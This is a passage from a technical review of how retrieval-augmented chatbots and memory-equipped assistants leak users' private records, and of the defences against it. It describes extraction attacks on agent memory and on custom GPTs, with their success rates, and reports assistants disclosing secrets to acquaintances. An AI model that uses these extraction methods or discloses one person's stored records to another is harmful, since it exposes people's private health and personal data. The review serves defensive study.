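These were base models without instruction tuning, and the datastore contained nothing private. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with a chat model and an archive of real conversations. In that setup, the chat history could also contain private records the model had repeated a few turns earlier.

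## Assistants that store their users' own conversations

In the experiments with medical dialogues and emails, the datastore stayed the same no matter how many messages the attacker sent. An assistant with memory adds to its datastore as people use it, so something a user types today can turn up in a search next month.

### How a chat becomes a record

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design. Short-term memory holds the current conversation, and the software clears it when a new one begins. Long-term memory is a datastore that persists across conversations, and the software searches it in the usual way whenever a message arrives. After the model responds, the software saves the message and response as a new record, sometimes as a summary, so conversations enter the datastore without anyone deciding to index them.

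Claude, a commercial assistant, has two separate memory features, according to Anthropic. One searches old chats when the user asks for something from them, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call. The other saves short notes on individual topics while the user is chatting. By default, these notes leave out health, religion, politics and similar subjects, and Claude never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers to memory, even on request.

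These limits apply to the notes, but the chats still contain whatever the user typed. If Marta asked Claude about her rash, the default settings should keep the rash out of the notes, but a later search of her old chats could still find it. She could avoid that by asking in an incognito chat, which Claude doesn't save to her history.

ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic, so users no longer choose which of their remarks the assistant will use later. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, says that the first version, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reviews the chat history and writes memories itself, and the 2026 version builds on that process. In an example from OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user once mentioned liking Thai food,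 and ChatGPT may take that into account when the user asks what to have for lunch.

The background process also rewrites memories as time passes, for example changing "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July". A leaked memory may then share few words with anything the user typed, so a test that checks the answer for text copied from the original chat could miss it.

The same remark can also end up in several places. Deleting a chat with Claude doesn't remove the memory entries made from it, except in an older version that Anthropic still offers to enterprise customers. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory created from it, and that logs of deleted memories may remain for up to 30 days. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) lists embeddings and caches as other possible copies. It proposes measuring what each copy still reveals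 after a deletion, since removing the original record may not be enough.

### One store for everybody, or one each

Suppose two employees, Nadia and Owen, use their company's HR assistant, which saves every message. Nadia writes that she is being treated for depression and would like shorter hours from March. A week later Owen, who manages another team, asks how to handle a request for shorter hours for health reasons. The assistant retrieves two records for each question (k = 2).

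| Stored message | Cosine with Owen's question | One shared store | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia: depression, shorter hours from March | 0.90 | Retrieved | Not searched |
| Owen: changes to the shift rota | 0.55 | Retrieved | Retrieved |
| Owen: a parking permit | 0.20 | Not retrieved | Retrieved |

With a shared store, the model receives Nadia's message when Owen asks an ordinary question, and may mention it in its reply. Owen doesn't know that she wrote anything.

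With separate stores, the software searches only Owen's records when he asks a question. In the notation used earlier, it computes R(q, D_Owen) instead of R(q, D), where D contains everybody's messages. Top-k retrieval can only return chunks from the collection it searches, so no question from Owen can retrieve Nadia's message through this search, however closely it matches.

They also make the assistant less useful. Owen's second result is now a message about parking, and he can't benefit from his colleagues' conversations. A support centre that wants to use old cases to help solve new ones needs a store that many people can search.

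Gao and colleagues looked at how three products separate users' memories. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0, which supplies memory software to developers, keeps everyone's records in the same database and filters each search by user identifier. The filter has the same effect as separate databases as long as it works. If a developer left it out, or attached the wrong identifier to a message, the assistant would again be searching a shared store.

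More than one person can also have access to an account's memory. Two people who use the same login share it, and on Anthropic's business plans, administrators can export members' memories along with their conversations.

Users may find it hard to tell which arrangement they have, because the chat windows could look alike. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 young people in China for *Ghost of the past*, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Only five understood how long-term memory worked. Some thought that memory was limited to a single conversation, and others thought that the assistant could share it with other users. The second belief is wrong for ChatGPT but would be right for Nadia's HR assistant.

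Separate stores keep one user's searches away from another user's records, but they don't control how an assistant uses its owner's records when dealing with somebody else. In the PrivacyBench experiment, each assistant searched only its owner's archive, yet still fetched secrets when acquaintances talked to it. Gao and colleagues found that a malicious outside tool connected to an assistant can also obtain records from a user's separate memory.

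### What agents reveal about earlier requests

Some of the clearest evidence on shared memory comes from agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent may keep past requests and solutions as worked examples. For example, a hospital agent might turn doctors' questions into database code. When a doctor asks a new question, the agent retrieves a few similar past questions and the code that answered them. This helps it write correct code, but an old question may name a patient.

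The 2025 attack MEXTRA targets this kind of memory. The attacker sends ordinary messages and tries to make the agent reveal the earlier requests it has just retrieved. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted two agents from this line of work. One answers questions about health records by writing code, and the other carries out tasks on websites. Each agent's memory held 200 records. The health agent retrieved four of them per message, and the web agent three.

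The researchers sent each agent 30 messages and repeated the test five times with each of five language models. Every message, with every model, made the agent reveal all the records it had retrieved.

Thirty messages that each retrieve four records can reach at most 120 of the 200 records in memory, or 60%, so they could not have leaked all of it. For the web agent, the limit is 90 records, or 45%. The actual shares would be lower if any record was retrieved more than once.

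The same researchers also tested a small RAG system that searched documents instead of past requests. The next table gives the share of messages that revealed retrieved text in each case.

| Model | Both agent memories: everything retrieved | Documents: at least one retrieved item | Documents: everything retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 100% | 95% | 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 100% | 98% | 20% |
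| Qwen3.5-plus | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Huang, Wu and colleagues conclude that memory is an especially risky case, while document search leaks often but incompletely. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the document store held only five documents, and a document's identifier could count as a leaked item even without its text. Three models also scored exactly 80% in all five repeats, which suggests that the figure depends more on the fixed set of messages than on the models. The memory result is more convincing because it held for two agents, though both were controlled test systems.

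When the document system retrieved four items instead of two, MiniMax-M2.5 revealed at least one of them in every reply, but the share of replies that revealed all of them fell from 21% to 6%. This fits the earlier finding that a model given more records often repeats only some of them.

Whether the message explicitly asked for the private text mattered more. In a third test, an agent could disclose private text through the tools it used. When messages explicitly asked for the text, between 27% and 100% of attempts obtained some of it, depending on the model and on how the tool passed text along. When the researchers removed the explicit request but kept the task, the share was never above 7%. An agent that discloses no private records in routine use may therefore still disclose them when someone asks.

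Tests that require an exact match miss some of these leaks. Huang, Wu and colleagues read 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 revealed private information. In 12 of those, their automatic test detected none of the retrieved items. *Spore* (2026), which studies personal identifiers in an agent's memory, uses a looser definition of success, in which the attacker needs only a short list of candidates that includes the right one. This makes sense for phone numbers, because someone with five possible numbers for Marta can try them all.

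Later attacks have higher reported success rates. *ADAM* (2026), which adapts its questions as it goes, substantially outperformed earlier attacks. Its best result across all experiments was a 100% success rate, which isn't typical.

Newer models still disclose private memories under other kinds of attack. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested six recent models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI with a memory system called Hindsight. An earlier attack, which gets an agent to store the attacker's text as trusted information, leaked private information in 22% to 52% of attempts, and the paper's own attack did so in 50% to 74%. Two other attacks obtained nothing from the two OpenAI models, both versions of GPT-5.6, so a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. These rates are not directly comparable with those for messages that only resemble a stored record.

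### When an answer becomes a new record

A leak can also create another copy of the private text. Suppose the medical site's chatbot gives the stranger Marta's phone number and then saves the conversation. Her number is now in the stranger's chat history as well as in her original exchange. If the site lets its chatbot search saved chats from all users, a third person with an itchy rash could retrieve the second copy, even after Marta's original exchange was deleted.

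Bodea and colleagues note that both a user's question and the chatbot's answer may contain private details. Either can persist in logs, conversation histories or caches and come up again in response to a later query, including one from another user, even if neither user intends it. They add that someone in the same session can bring up earlier exchanges by accident, which would be a problem on a shared tablet at a pharmacy counter, for example.

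To save time and money, an operator may cache finished answers and reuse one when someone asks a similar question. If all users share the cache, Owen could receive an answer based on Nadia's private memory without any search of her records. Keeping users' memories separate wouldn't prevent this, because the private text would already be in the saved answer.

The review found that most proposals for protecting stored questions examine only the words in them, and few consider which information each user is entitled to see. This is a serious gap for an assistant with several users, because showing Nadia's message to Owen in his search results would expose private information, even though Nadia can safely see it in her own.

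### Files uploaded to custom GPTs

Most of the systems described so far were built for research, but Qi, Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial product, OpenAI's custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that people can set up with their own instructions and files. Everyone who uses a particular custom GPT searches the same store of files, but those files come from its creator and aren't a record of other users' chats.

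The researchers picked 25 custom GPTs at random from fields such as medicine, law, finance and cybersecurity. The GPTs either refused the request that had worked on open models or returned nothing. A more elaborate message succeeded on all 25 by March 2024. Seventeen returned text from their files after one message and the other eight after two. Successful messages yielded about 750 words on average. The researchers didn't need to know what was in the files, because they asked each GPT to suggest questions about its own subject.

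They then measured how much text they could extract with 100 questions. They recovered 41% of the first Harry Potter novel, which has 77,000 words, from a custom GPT about Harry Potter. They also recovered 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection of recent Wikipedia articles from a custom GPT they had built themselves.

The second GPT leaked more text than the first, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the novel. It looks much safer by percentage because its store is about twenty times the length of the book. At 750 words per answer, 100 answers could contain at most 75,000 words, or just under 5% of the Wikipedia collection, so the 3% extracted was well over half of what the attack could have obtained.

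Custom GPTs can also leak files without similarity search. Qi, Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that obtained uploaded files through ChatGPT's tool for running code. An operator could block leaks through either the code tool or the search without changing the other.

These results are from tests in March 2024. OpenAI has since changed the models behind ChatGPT several times, so the 100% success rate is not a reliable estimate for a custom GPT today. ChatGPT's memory feature launched in April 2024, and the assistant now draws on users' conversations as well as the files people choose to upload. Each user's conversations are in a separate memory, so the attack's success on shared files doesn't mean that one user could retrieve another's chats in the same way.

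### Recognising a retrieval leak

News that a chatbot has "leaked conversations" can refer to different kinds of failure. A tracker on a web page may send what users type to an advertising company. An operator may leave a database open to the internet, where anyone can read it without using the chatbot. A user may create a public link to a chat, which a search engine may then list. None of these leaks involves the assistant retrieving one customer's record in response to another's message, so changing the retriever or the model's instructions wouldn't have prevented them.

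To confirm a retrieval leak, an investigator needs the chatbot's reply, the chunks the software retrieved to generate it, and the identity of each chunk's owner. A screenshot of a reply containing a stranger's name isn't enough, because the model could have memorised the name in training or made it up, and an ordinary user can't see the retrieved chunks to check.

Real leaks could also easily go unnoticed. Owen might think a remark about an employee with depression was a made-up example, and Nadia would never see his conversation. The operator could discover the leak from its logs, but only if they recorded which chunks each search returned and somebody had a reason to look.

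## Protections before the text reaches the model

The language model can only repeat records that the search puts into its input. An operator can therefore prevent a leak by changing what the datastore holds or which chunks the search returns.

### Checking permissions during the search

With a permission check, every chunk has a label listing who may read it, and the software excludes chunks the logged-in user may not read before it ranks the rest. The simplest version keeps Nadia's and Owen's chunks in separate stores. A company with shared files can label them by group instead, so that Owen's search covers the staff handbook and his team's files but not Nadia's messages.

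The software has to check permissions before it ranks the chunks. If it ranked first and kept only the top two (k = 2), Owen's question about shorter hours might return two messages from colleagues that he isn't allowed to read. The check would then remove both, and the model would receive nothing, even if the third-ranked chunk was a handbook page that Owen could read.

A permission check doesn't depend on how anyone words a message, because the wording doesn't change who is logged in. It can still fail through ordinary mistakes. If the software joins two records before cutting them into chunks, a chunk with text from both needs the stricter of the two permission labels. The labels also have to change when someone leaves a team, and the software must take the user's identity from the login, never from the message. In its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, OWASP,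 a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, advises operators to use databases that enforce permissions, keep different groups' data strictly apart, and log what each search retrieves.

Permission checks don't help when the operator wants all users to draw on the same dialogues. The operator of the medical advice site wants every visitor to benefit from the doctor's reply to Marta, so it can't restrict the exchange to the two of them. But if the exchange is open to everyone, the stranger's search can return Marta's phone number along with the advice, because both are in the same chunk and the permission label applies to the whole chunk.

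### Removing identifiers before indexing

The site could instead remove the phone number. Redaction software looks for names, numbers, addresses and similar details in each record and deletes them or replaces them with a marker such as "[name]". A stranger could still retrieve Marta's exchange, and the model could still copy it, but the copy would no longer include the phone number.

Deleting names and digits probably changes the search results very little, because embeddings represent them poorly. Bodea and colleagues warn that anonymising the raw text can make both the embeddings and the answers worse. This seems more likely when the software also removes places, dates or the names of medicines.

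Software also misses some identifiers, because people misspell their own names, write phone numbers out in words, and have names like Rose or Mark that are also ordinary words. If an archive of 200,000 dialogues contains an average of two identifiers per dialogue and the software finds 99% of them, 4,000 will remain in the datastore.

Even if redaction removed every name and number, the remaining details could still identify someone. In *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who has just returned from the cancer department of a named hospital and says the chemotherapy is going well. The message names nobody, but a colleague who knows where the writer was that morning would recognise them. Deleting every named person, place and thing would help, but earlier work cited in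 the paper found that this leaves almost no useful information in the text.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about anyone who could be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. An archive without names can therefore still contain personal data, in which case its operator has legal duties towards the people in it.

### Replacing records with synthetic ones

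Zeng and colleagues propose giving the model a newly written version of each record. Their method, SAGE, has two stages. In the first stage, a language model lists the important attributes in a few sample records, such as a patient's symptoms or the doctor's advice. A model then extracts those attributes from each record, and another model writes a new text from the extracted points alone. In the second stage, one model compares the new text with the original and flags anything that could identify someone, and another revises it. They repeat this until the model making the comparison judges the text safe.

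The researchers tested SAGE with the attacks from their earlier work. They sent 250 messages, and the system retrieved one chunk for each. They mixed the email details into Wikipedia passages. The leak counts below are for GPT-3.5-turbo. The answer scores are for a small Llama 3 model and measure how closely its answers to new patients' questions matched the real doctors' answers.

| Text given to the model | Disease-matched excerpts | Personal details from emails | Dialogue excerpts from random web text | Answer score (ROUGE-L) |
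|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 75 | 167 | 49 | 0.079 |
| Simple paraphrases | 42 | 28 | 33 | 0.095 |
| SAGE, first stage only | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.096 |
| SAGE, both stages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.094 |

The zero for personal details is good evidence, because a phone number counts as a leak whatever words surround it. The other two zeros are weaker evidence, because an excerpt counted only if it shared at least ten consecutive tokens with the original, which newly written text rarely does. Marta's neighbours could still recognise a synthetic patient with her age, her tablets and her rash.

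The answer scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The model scored higher with synthetic records than with the originals, but it scored 0.077 with no records. If the originals hardly helped, matching their score is little evidence that the synthetic records are useful. Simple paraphrases also raised the score, so the improvement may come from tidier prose. The results on general-knowledge questions are more convincing. On one standard set, the share of exactly correct answers was 24% with the original texts and 38% with the synthetic ones.

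Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested SAGE on Harry Potter and Pokémon texts for their 2026 benchmark. It reduced the similarity in meaning between answers and retrieved text to an average of 53 out of 100, lower than the other three protections they compared. They left out the medical dialogues and the Enron emails because of the cost. They estimate that rewriting 112,000 dialogues would cost about $217 and 517,000 emails about $6,100, and that each job would take more than ten days.

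Rewriting costs about a fifth of a cent per dialogue, so price alone shouldn't stop a hospital. A more serious obstacle is that a model has to read every original dialogue. Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a hospital that copied their setup would send its whole archive to an outside company. When they used the small Llama 3 model for either step of the first stage, the answers were worse than with no retrieval. Today's open models are much stronger, so a hospital could probably do the rewriting on its own computers.

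The originals may also stay on the server. The system that Zeng and colleagues describe searches the original records and then passes on the synthetic version of whatever it finds. This keeps the search accurate, but an operator who wanted to delete the originals would have to index the synthetic texts instead, as Qi, Sahu and colleagues did.

### Similarity thresholds

With a similarity threshold, the software discards any chunk that isn't close enough to the query, even if this leaves the model with no retrieved text. A question about the weather in Lisbon would no longer retrieve two patients' records.

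In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng and colleagues used the smaller Llama 2 model to test several limits on the distance between a query and a chunk. The table shows what 250 messages of each kind extracted. The last column gives the average ROUGE-L score of the system's answers to 1,000 held-out patient questions.

| Distance limit | Dialogues: excerpts, disease questions | Dialogues: excerpts, random web text | Emails: excerpts, random web text | Emails: personal details, stock phrases | Answer score on dialogues |
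|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 157 | 121 | 82 | 116 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 166 | 113 | 75 | 95 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 158 | 63 | 47 | 85 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 5 | 7 | 33 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A limit of 0.6 almost eliminated the leaks triggered by random web text, which has no good match in a medical archive, but did not reduce those triggered by questions about diseases. The stranger who asks about itching arms would still retrieve Marta's exchange, because a chatbot has to accept such questions to be useful to patients.

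The results for the stock phrases on the emails fall in between. At a threshold of 0.6, the number of emails retrieved dropped from 352 to 41, but those 41 still yielded 33 personal details, or 0.8 per email, compared with 0.33 without a threshold. The remaining emails were probably short and contained little besides a request to call or write, so the threshold removed many harmless emails but kept some of the most revealing.

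Only the strictest limit stopped the disease questions, and it reduced the answer score by 30%. The score was still far above the 0.10 the model achieved without retrieval, so many held-out questions must have had an extremely close match in the archive. Perhaps the archive contains near-duplicate dialogues. In an archive without them, a limit of 0.2 would probably reduce the score much more.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over to another system

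An operator can't copy the figure of 0.6 directly. Zeng and colleagues call their measure the L2 norm, which suggests ordinary distances, but Chroma uses squared distances by default. For embeddings of length 1, an ordinary distance of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82, and a squared distance of 0.6 corresponds to 0.70. Neither conversion is valid if the lengths vary.

The distances appear to have been squared. At a limit of 0.4, the disease questions still retrieved 127 dialogues. With ordinary distances, each dialogue would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with a very short question, which seems too high for a dialogue that also describes someone's age, history and medicines. With squared distances, 0.80 would be enough.

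The 2026 benchmark uses cosine similarity directly, and its results look quite different. Qi, Sahu and colleagues raised the minimum cosine in steps from −1, which excludes nothing, to 0.7. A minimum of 0.3 clearly reduced what random text and calculated strings could retrieve, but had less effect on attacks written in natural language. At 0.5 and above, nearly all the attacks retrieved almost nothing. But recall, the share of relevant records that the search finds, dropped sharply between 0.3 and 0.7.

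The two studies can be compared at a distance limit of 1.0, which for embeddings of length 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5 whether or not the distance is squared. In Zeng and colleagues' test, that limit blocked almost nothing, and random web text still retrieved 172 dialogues, compared with 178 without a limit. In the benchmark, a minimum similarity of 0.5 blocked almost everything. The results probably differ because embedding models spread their scores differently, so an operator should set the threshold for each model using both real patient questions and test attacks.

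The benchmark's main scores can also make a threshold look harmful. With a threshold, the average retrieval score for messages that resemble ordinary requests for information rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, while the score for an attack with calculated strings fell from 60.9% to 24.0%. The score is a share of all the records retrieved, and a threshold reduces that total. If the threshold mostly removes repeats and weak matches, the score can rise even though the attacker gets fewer records.

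### Re-ranking

Many RAG systems use a second model, called a re-ranker, to reorder the retrieved chunks by their relevance to the question. Zeng and colleagues placed the most relevant chunk closest to the question to test whether directing the language model's attention to relevant text would also reduce leaks.

Re-ranking had almost no effect on the dialogues. Attacks using random web text extracted 113 excerpts with re-ranking and 118 without it, and attacks using disease questions extracted 138 with it and 135 without. On the emails, the number of excerpts extracted using random text fell from 55 to 40 with re-ranking, but repeated runs of the same test without re-ranking differed by more than that.

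The small effect is unsurprising because the re-ranker only changed the order of two chunks, and the model still received both. An operator could instead retrieve twenty chunks and keep the two that the re-ranker ranks highest, so the other eighteen would never reach the model. But a good re-ranker would keep Marta's exchange for a question about itching arms, because the exchange is relevant.

### Queries that are too close to one record

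A threshold removes chunks that are too far from the query. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) remove a chunk that is suspiciously close in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a datastore contains a particular document that they already have or know well. For a clinic's archive, the answer could reveal that somebody was a patient there. The attacker's message usually contains much of the document, so it is extremely similar to that document and much less similar to the others.

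Their method, Mirabel, compares each query with all n chunks in the datastore and sets aside the highest cosine. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others, and from these the highest value that n ordinary scores would be likely to produce:

limit = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n)

Here c depends on the false alarm rate the operator will accept, and at 5% it is about 2.97. The formula comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. Suppose an archive holds 200,000 dialogues, and their cosine similarities to a query have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The limit is 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.68. If the closest dialogue scores 0.75, the software hides it and gives the model the next dialogues in the ranking. The attacker gets roughly the answer the chatbot would give if the hidden dialogue weren't in the archive.

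Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel against three attacks on three collections of scientific and medical text. For two of the attacks, it detected at least 93% of the attacking messages about stored documents. The third attack uses natural-looking questions. GPT-4o, asked to identify malicious messages by their wording, caught fewer than 2% of these questions, while Mirabel seems to have caught 90%, 93% and 67% on the three collections. (These figures are under the wrong headings in the paper's table, but only this order fits the reported accuracy.) Mirabel reduced that attack's average advantage over guessing from 35 percentage points to 3.

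False alarms were much more common than the 5% the formula predicts. On a collection of about 3,600 medical documents, Mirabel caught every message from one of the attacks, but only 76% of the messages it flagged were attacks on stored documents. The test contained equal numbers of such attacks and other messages, so Mirabel must have flagged about 31% of the others. Some of those were attacks on documents that the collection didn't hold, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it flags some ordinary questions too.

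Ordinary users therefore lose some good results. In a test that searched Wikipedia, the share of searches whose top five results contained the answer fell from 22% to 17% on one set of questions and from 58% to 52% on another. Answer accuracy fell less, with exact matches dropping from 27% to 25% and from 73% to 70%, probably because several Wikipedia passages often contain the same fact. The loss could be greater in a medical archive, where the hidden dialogue might be the only one about a patient's disease.

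Mirabel wasn't designed to stop similarity-based attacks, and these results don't show that it would. An attacker who asks about back pain isn't looking for a particular record, and hundreds of dialogues may be about equally close to the question. None of them would stand out, so Mirabel would hide nothing. If only one dialogue is about a rare disease, Mirabel might protect that patient, but it would then also hide the dialogue from honest patients with the same disease.

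### Random projection of the embeddings

In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) change the embeddings themselves. They multiply every stored embedding v by P, a table of random numbers that the operator keeps secret. This produces a shorter list, Pv, which had 100 numbers in their main tests. The software multiplies each query's embedding by the same table and searches among the shortened lists.

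Projection approximately preserves distances and angles. If two embeddings have a cosine of c, the cosine after projection to 100 numbers typically differs from it by about (1 − c²)/10. In the earlier example, Marta's exchange (record A) had a cosine of 0.96, so the error would be about 0.008. Records B and C, with cosines of 0.48 and 0.36, would have errors of about 0.08 and 0.09, so they could swap places in the ranking, but Marta's exchange would almost certainly stay first.

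Yao and colleagues compared RAG with and without projection, letting the attacker send the same query up to ten times. They counted leaked items for the emails and web text, and measured leaks as a percentage for the court cases. F1 measures how well the answers match the correct ones, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, so lower is better.

| Datastore and model | Leakage without projection | Leakage with projection | Quality without projection | Quality with projection |
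|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, GPT-2 | 217 | 3 | Perplexity 1.58 | Perplexity 2.05 |
| European court cases, Llama 3 1B | 37.9% | 2.2% | F1 97.2 | F1 66.7 |
| European court cases, Qwen3-4B | 21.3% | 2.1% | F1 97.3 | F1 95.4 |
| Web text, Llama 3 8B | 358 | 23 | Perplexity 2.83 | Perplexity 2.96 |

These are very large reductions for a method that adds almost no time to each answer. The drop in quality depended heavily on the model, and the smallest Llama model lost 30 points.

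Yao and colleagues' explanation, that projection makes the search return a near neighbour instead of the best match, doesn't fully account for the results. In an ordinary RAG system, the neighbour is also a real record, and the model receives its original text. An attacker looking for Tom's number might get a colleague's instead, but one who wants anybody's number should do about as well as without projection.

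Another result makes the explanation harder to accept. Yao and colleagues also tested a variant designed to satisfy differential privacy, which limits the length of the projected embeddings and adds noise. These changes should disturb the ranking even more, but with Qwen3-4B on the court cases, the variant leaked between 14% and 25%, many times more than projection alone. Until other researchers reproduce the low figures and explain them, an operator shouldn't rely on projection to stop a chatbot from copying private conversations.

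Inaccurate retrieval can also produce false answers. In one example from the paper, an attacker asks which of two film directors was born first. The protected system, a kNN-LM, gets the order right but gives a wrong birth date for each. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the real dates stay private. But in a chatbot that discusses medicines, an invented dose would be dangerous.

### How thoroughly researchers have tested these protections

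Bodea and colleagues rate each type of protection for relevance and maturity. For relevance, a protection gets 2 points for each paper that implements it or devotes a section to it, 1 for each that discusses it, and 0.5 for each that only mentions it. They rescale the totals to between 0 and 1. Maturity is the average of three shares: papers with public code, papers that test more than one dataset, and papers that discuss deployment costs.

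| Protection | Relevance | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers from the records | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Retrieval strategy, including re-ranking | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Distance measures and thresholds | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic records | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The maturity ratings measure how much researchers have written about a protection and how they tested it, not how well it works. Synthetic records rate highest because their rating rests on a single paper that met two of the three criteria. Companies have used access control in other software for decades, but it rates lowest because few of the eight papers that recommend it for RAG published code or ran broad tests.

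Bodea and colleagues found no experiments that applied several protections in sequence, for example to measure how much redaction limits the damage from a mistake in the permissions. Choi and colleagues did test one combination, adding Mirabel to a system that uses differential privacy while it writes the answer. The attackers' advantage fell in six of nine tests, but the answers remained poor, with 2% to 5% exactly right on one set of questions, compared with 26% to 31% for ordinary RAG.

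## Protections while the answer is written

If a stranger could still get Marta's phone number despite permission checks and redaction, the operator can screen the stranger's message, change what the model receives, change how the model selects words, or check the answer before sending it.

### Instructions and message screening

The simplest protection is a one-sentence instruction to the model not to repeat the retrieved text. *RAG Security and Privacy* calls this a basic mitigation. It requires no extra software, but its effect depends on the model.

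Without a privacy instruction, models differ a lot in how often they disclose secrets. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that simulated assistants with no such instruction disclosed a secret in 15.8% of conversations on average. GPT-5-Nano did so in 6.3% of conversations, while Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 26.6% of conversations with direct questions.

An instruction may also reduce leaks of one kind of detail but not another. When Zeng and colleagues told GPT-Neo to avoid sensitive content, it output 7 phone numbers from its training data instead of 27, but slightly more email addresses. This is weak evidence about modern chatbots, because GPT-Neo was never trained to follow instructions.

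With message screening, a second language model checks each message for attempts to extract records before the search runs. If it detects one, the software rejects the message and retrieves nothing. A screen can recognise an open request to copy text, but it misses leakage through ordinary-looking questions like the one from the stranger with itching arms, who has no bad intent to detect. Screens can also reject harmless messages, such as a patient's request for the chatbot to repeat its last answer.

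A screen that blocked extraction requests in English still left leakage of 7.5% and 17.5% in two other languages, according to *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. Operators therefore have to test a screen in every language their users write in.

*RAG-CT* (2026) reports that a newer defence, which scans the prompt, reduced the success rate of two attacks on healthcare text to zero and kept that of two more sophisticated attacks below 10%. An attack succeeded if the answer contained at least one identifier, such as a name, a phone number or a date of birth. Illnesses did not count as identifiers, so an answer that described Marta's rash and her tablets without naming her would have counted as safe.

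### Four defences compared

In their 2026 benchmark, Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested four defences against six attacks on the same four collections of English text.

| Defence | What it does | Where it helped most | Where it helped least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message screen | Rejects suspicious messages before the search | Open requests to copy | Ordinary-looking questions |
| Similarity threshold | Discards weak matches | Messages that aren't natural language | Questions close to the archive's subject |
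| Protective instruction | Tells the model not to reveal private text | Open requests to copy | Ordinary-looking questions |
| Summary instruction | Tells the model to summarise only what the question needs | Word-for-word copying under all six attacks | It doesn't affect the search |

The researchers conclude that the threshold gave the strongest protection overall and that no single defence was complete. This ranking depends on the attacks they chose. Five of the six used the same explicit command to copy, so a screen or an instruction that dealt with that command would do well in most of the tests. Either would help much less in a chatbot whose users mostly ask normal questions.

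A defence against copying also has little to remove from answers to such questions, because the model mostly writes them in its own words.

### Summarising the records first

Zeng and colleagues tested a more thorough kind of summary, in which a second model shortened each record before the main model received it. Given the user's message and one record, the second model passed on only the parts relevant to the message, or nothing if no part was relevant. In one version it had to copy those parts exactly, and in the other it could reword them. The main model was the smaller Llama 2, and each test used 250 messages.

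| Measure | No summary | Exact extracts | Rewording allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues: copied excerpts, random web text | 117 | 64 | 51 |
| Dialogues: disease-matched excerpts, disease questions | 89 | 42 | 41 |
| Emails: copied excerpts, random web text | 114 | 86 | 63 |
| Emails: personal details, stock phrases | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Dialogues: answer score (ROUGE-L) | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Summarising roughly halved the copying from the medical dialogues but hardly changed the number of personal details leaked from the emails. This makes sense because the summary keeps whatever the message asks about. If a patient asks about itching arms, Marta's phone number is irrelevant and the summary will probably leave it out. But if an attacker writes "Please call me at", Tom's phone number is the most relevant part of his email.

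The email result rests on very small counts. The same model had revealed 107 details in the main test, when the search returned 322 different emails instead of 134. (Zeng and colleagues write that the number of details even increased, which their table doesn't show.)

The cost was severe. The answer score fell from 0.39 to 0.13, and the model scored 0.10 with no retrieval at all, so by this measure the archive had become almost useless. ROUGE-L rewards shared wording, so it could penalise a good answer for using different words from the doctor's. But the exact extracts scored as badly as the reworded ones, so rewording in the summaries can't be the main reason. The additional model probably discarded much of the doctors' advice. A current model might summarise better, but an operator would need to check this on real questions before relying on it. (Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to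 a distance threshold, but the figures come from the summarising test.)

The benchmark's summary instruction needs no additional model, and it also reduced copying outside English. When messages combined random tokens with a command to copy, the instruction lowered the average word overlap between the answers and the retrieved text from 61 to 36 out of 100 on the Chinese medical archive and from 100 to 4 on the Vietnamese one.

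### Adding noise to the choice of words

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Decoding*, add random noise to the scores from which the software chooses each token, so that the answer is less likely to follow a record word for word. For each token, the software goes through these steps:

1. It treats the scores as one long arrow, like an embedding, and shortens the arrow if it is longer than a fixed limit C. Changing one retrieved record can then move the scores by a distance of at most 2C.
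2. It checks how confident the model is. If the top token has a high probability and a clear lead over the next one, the software adds only a little noise and chooses the token.
3. Otherwise, it calculates a larger amount of noise for this token, adds it to all the scores and chooses the token.
4. It adds the privacy cost of each token with the larger noise to a running total.

The amount of noise in step 3 is

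σ = σ₀ × 3 × r × (0.7 + 0.3H + 0.2/(1 + 0.1t) + 0.3(1 − p))

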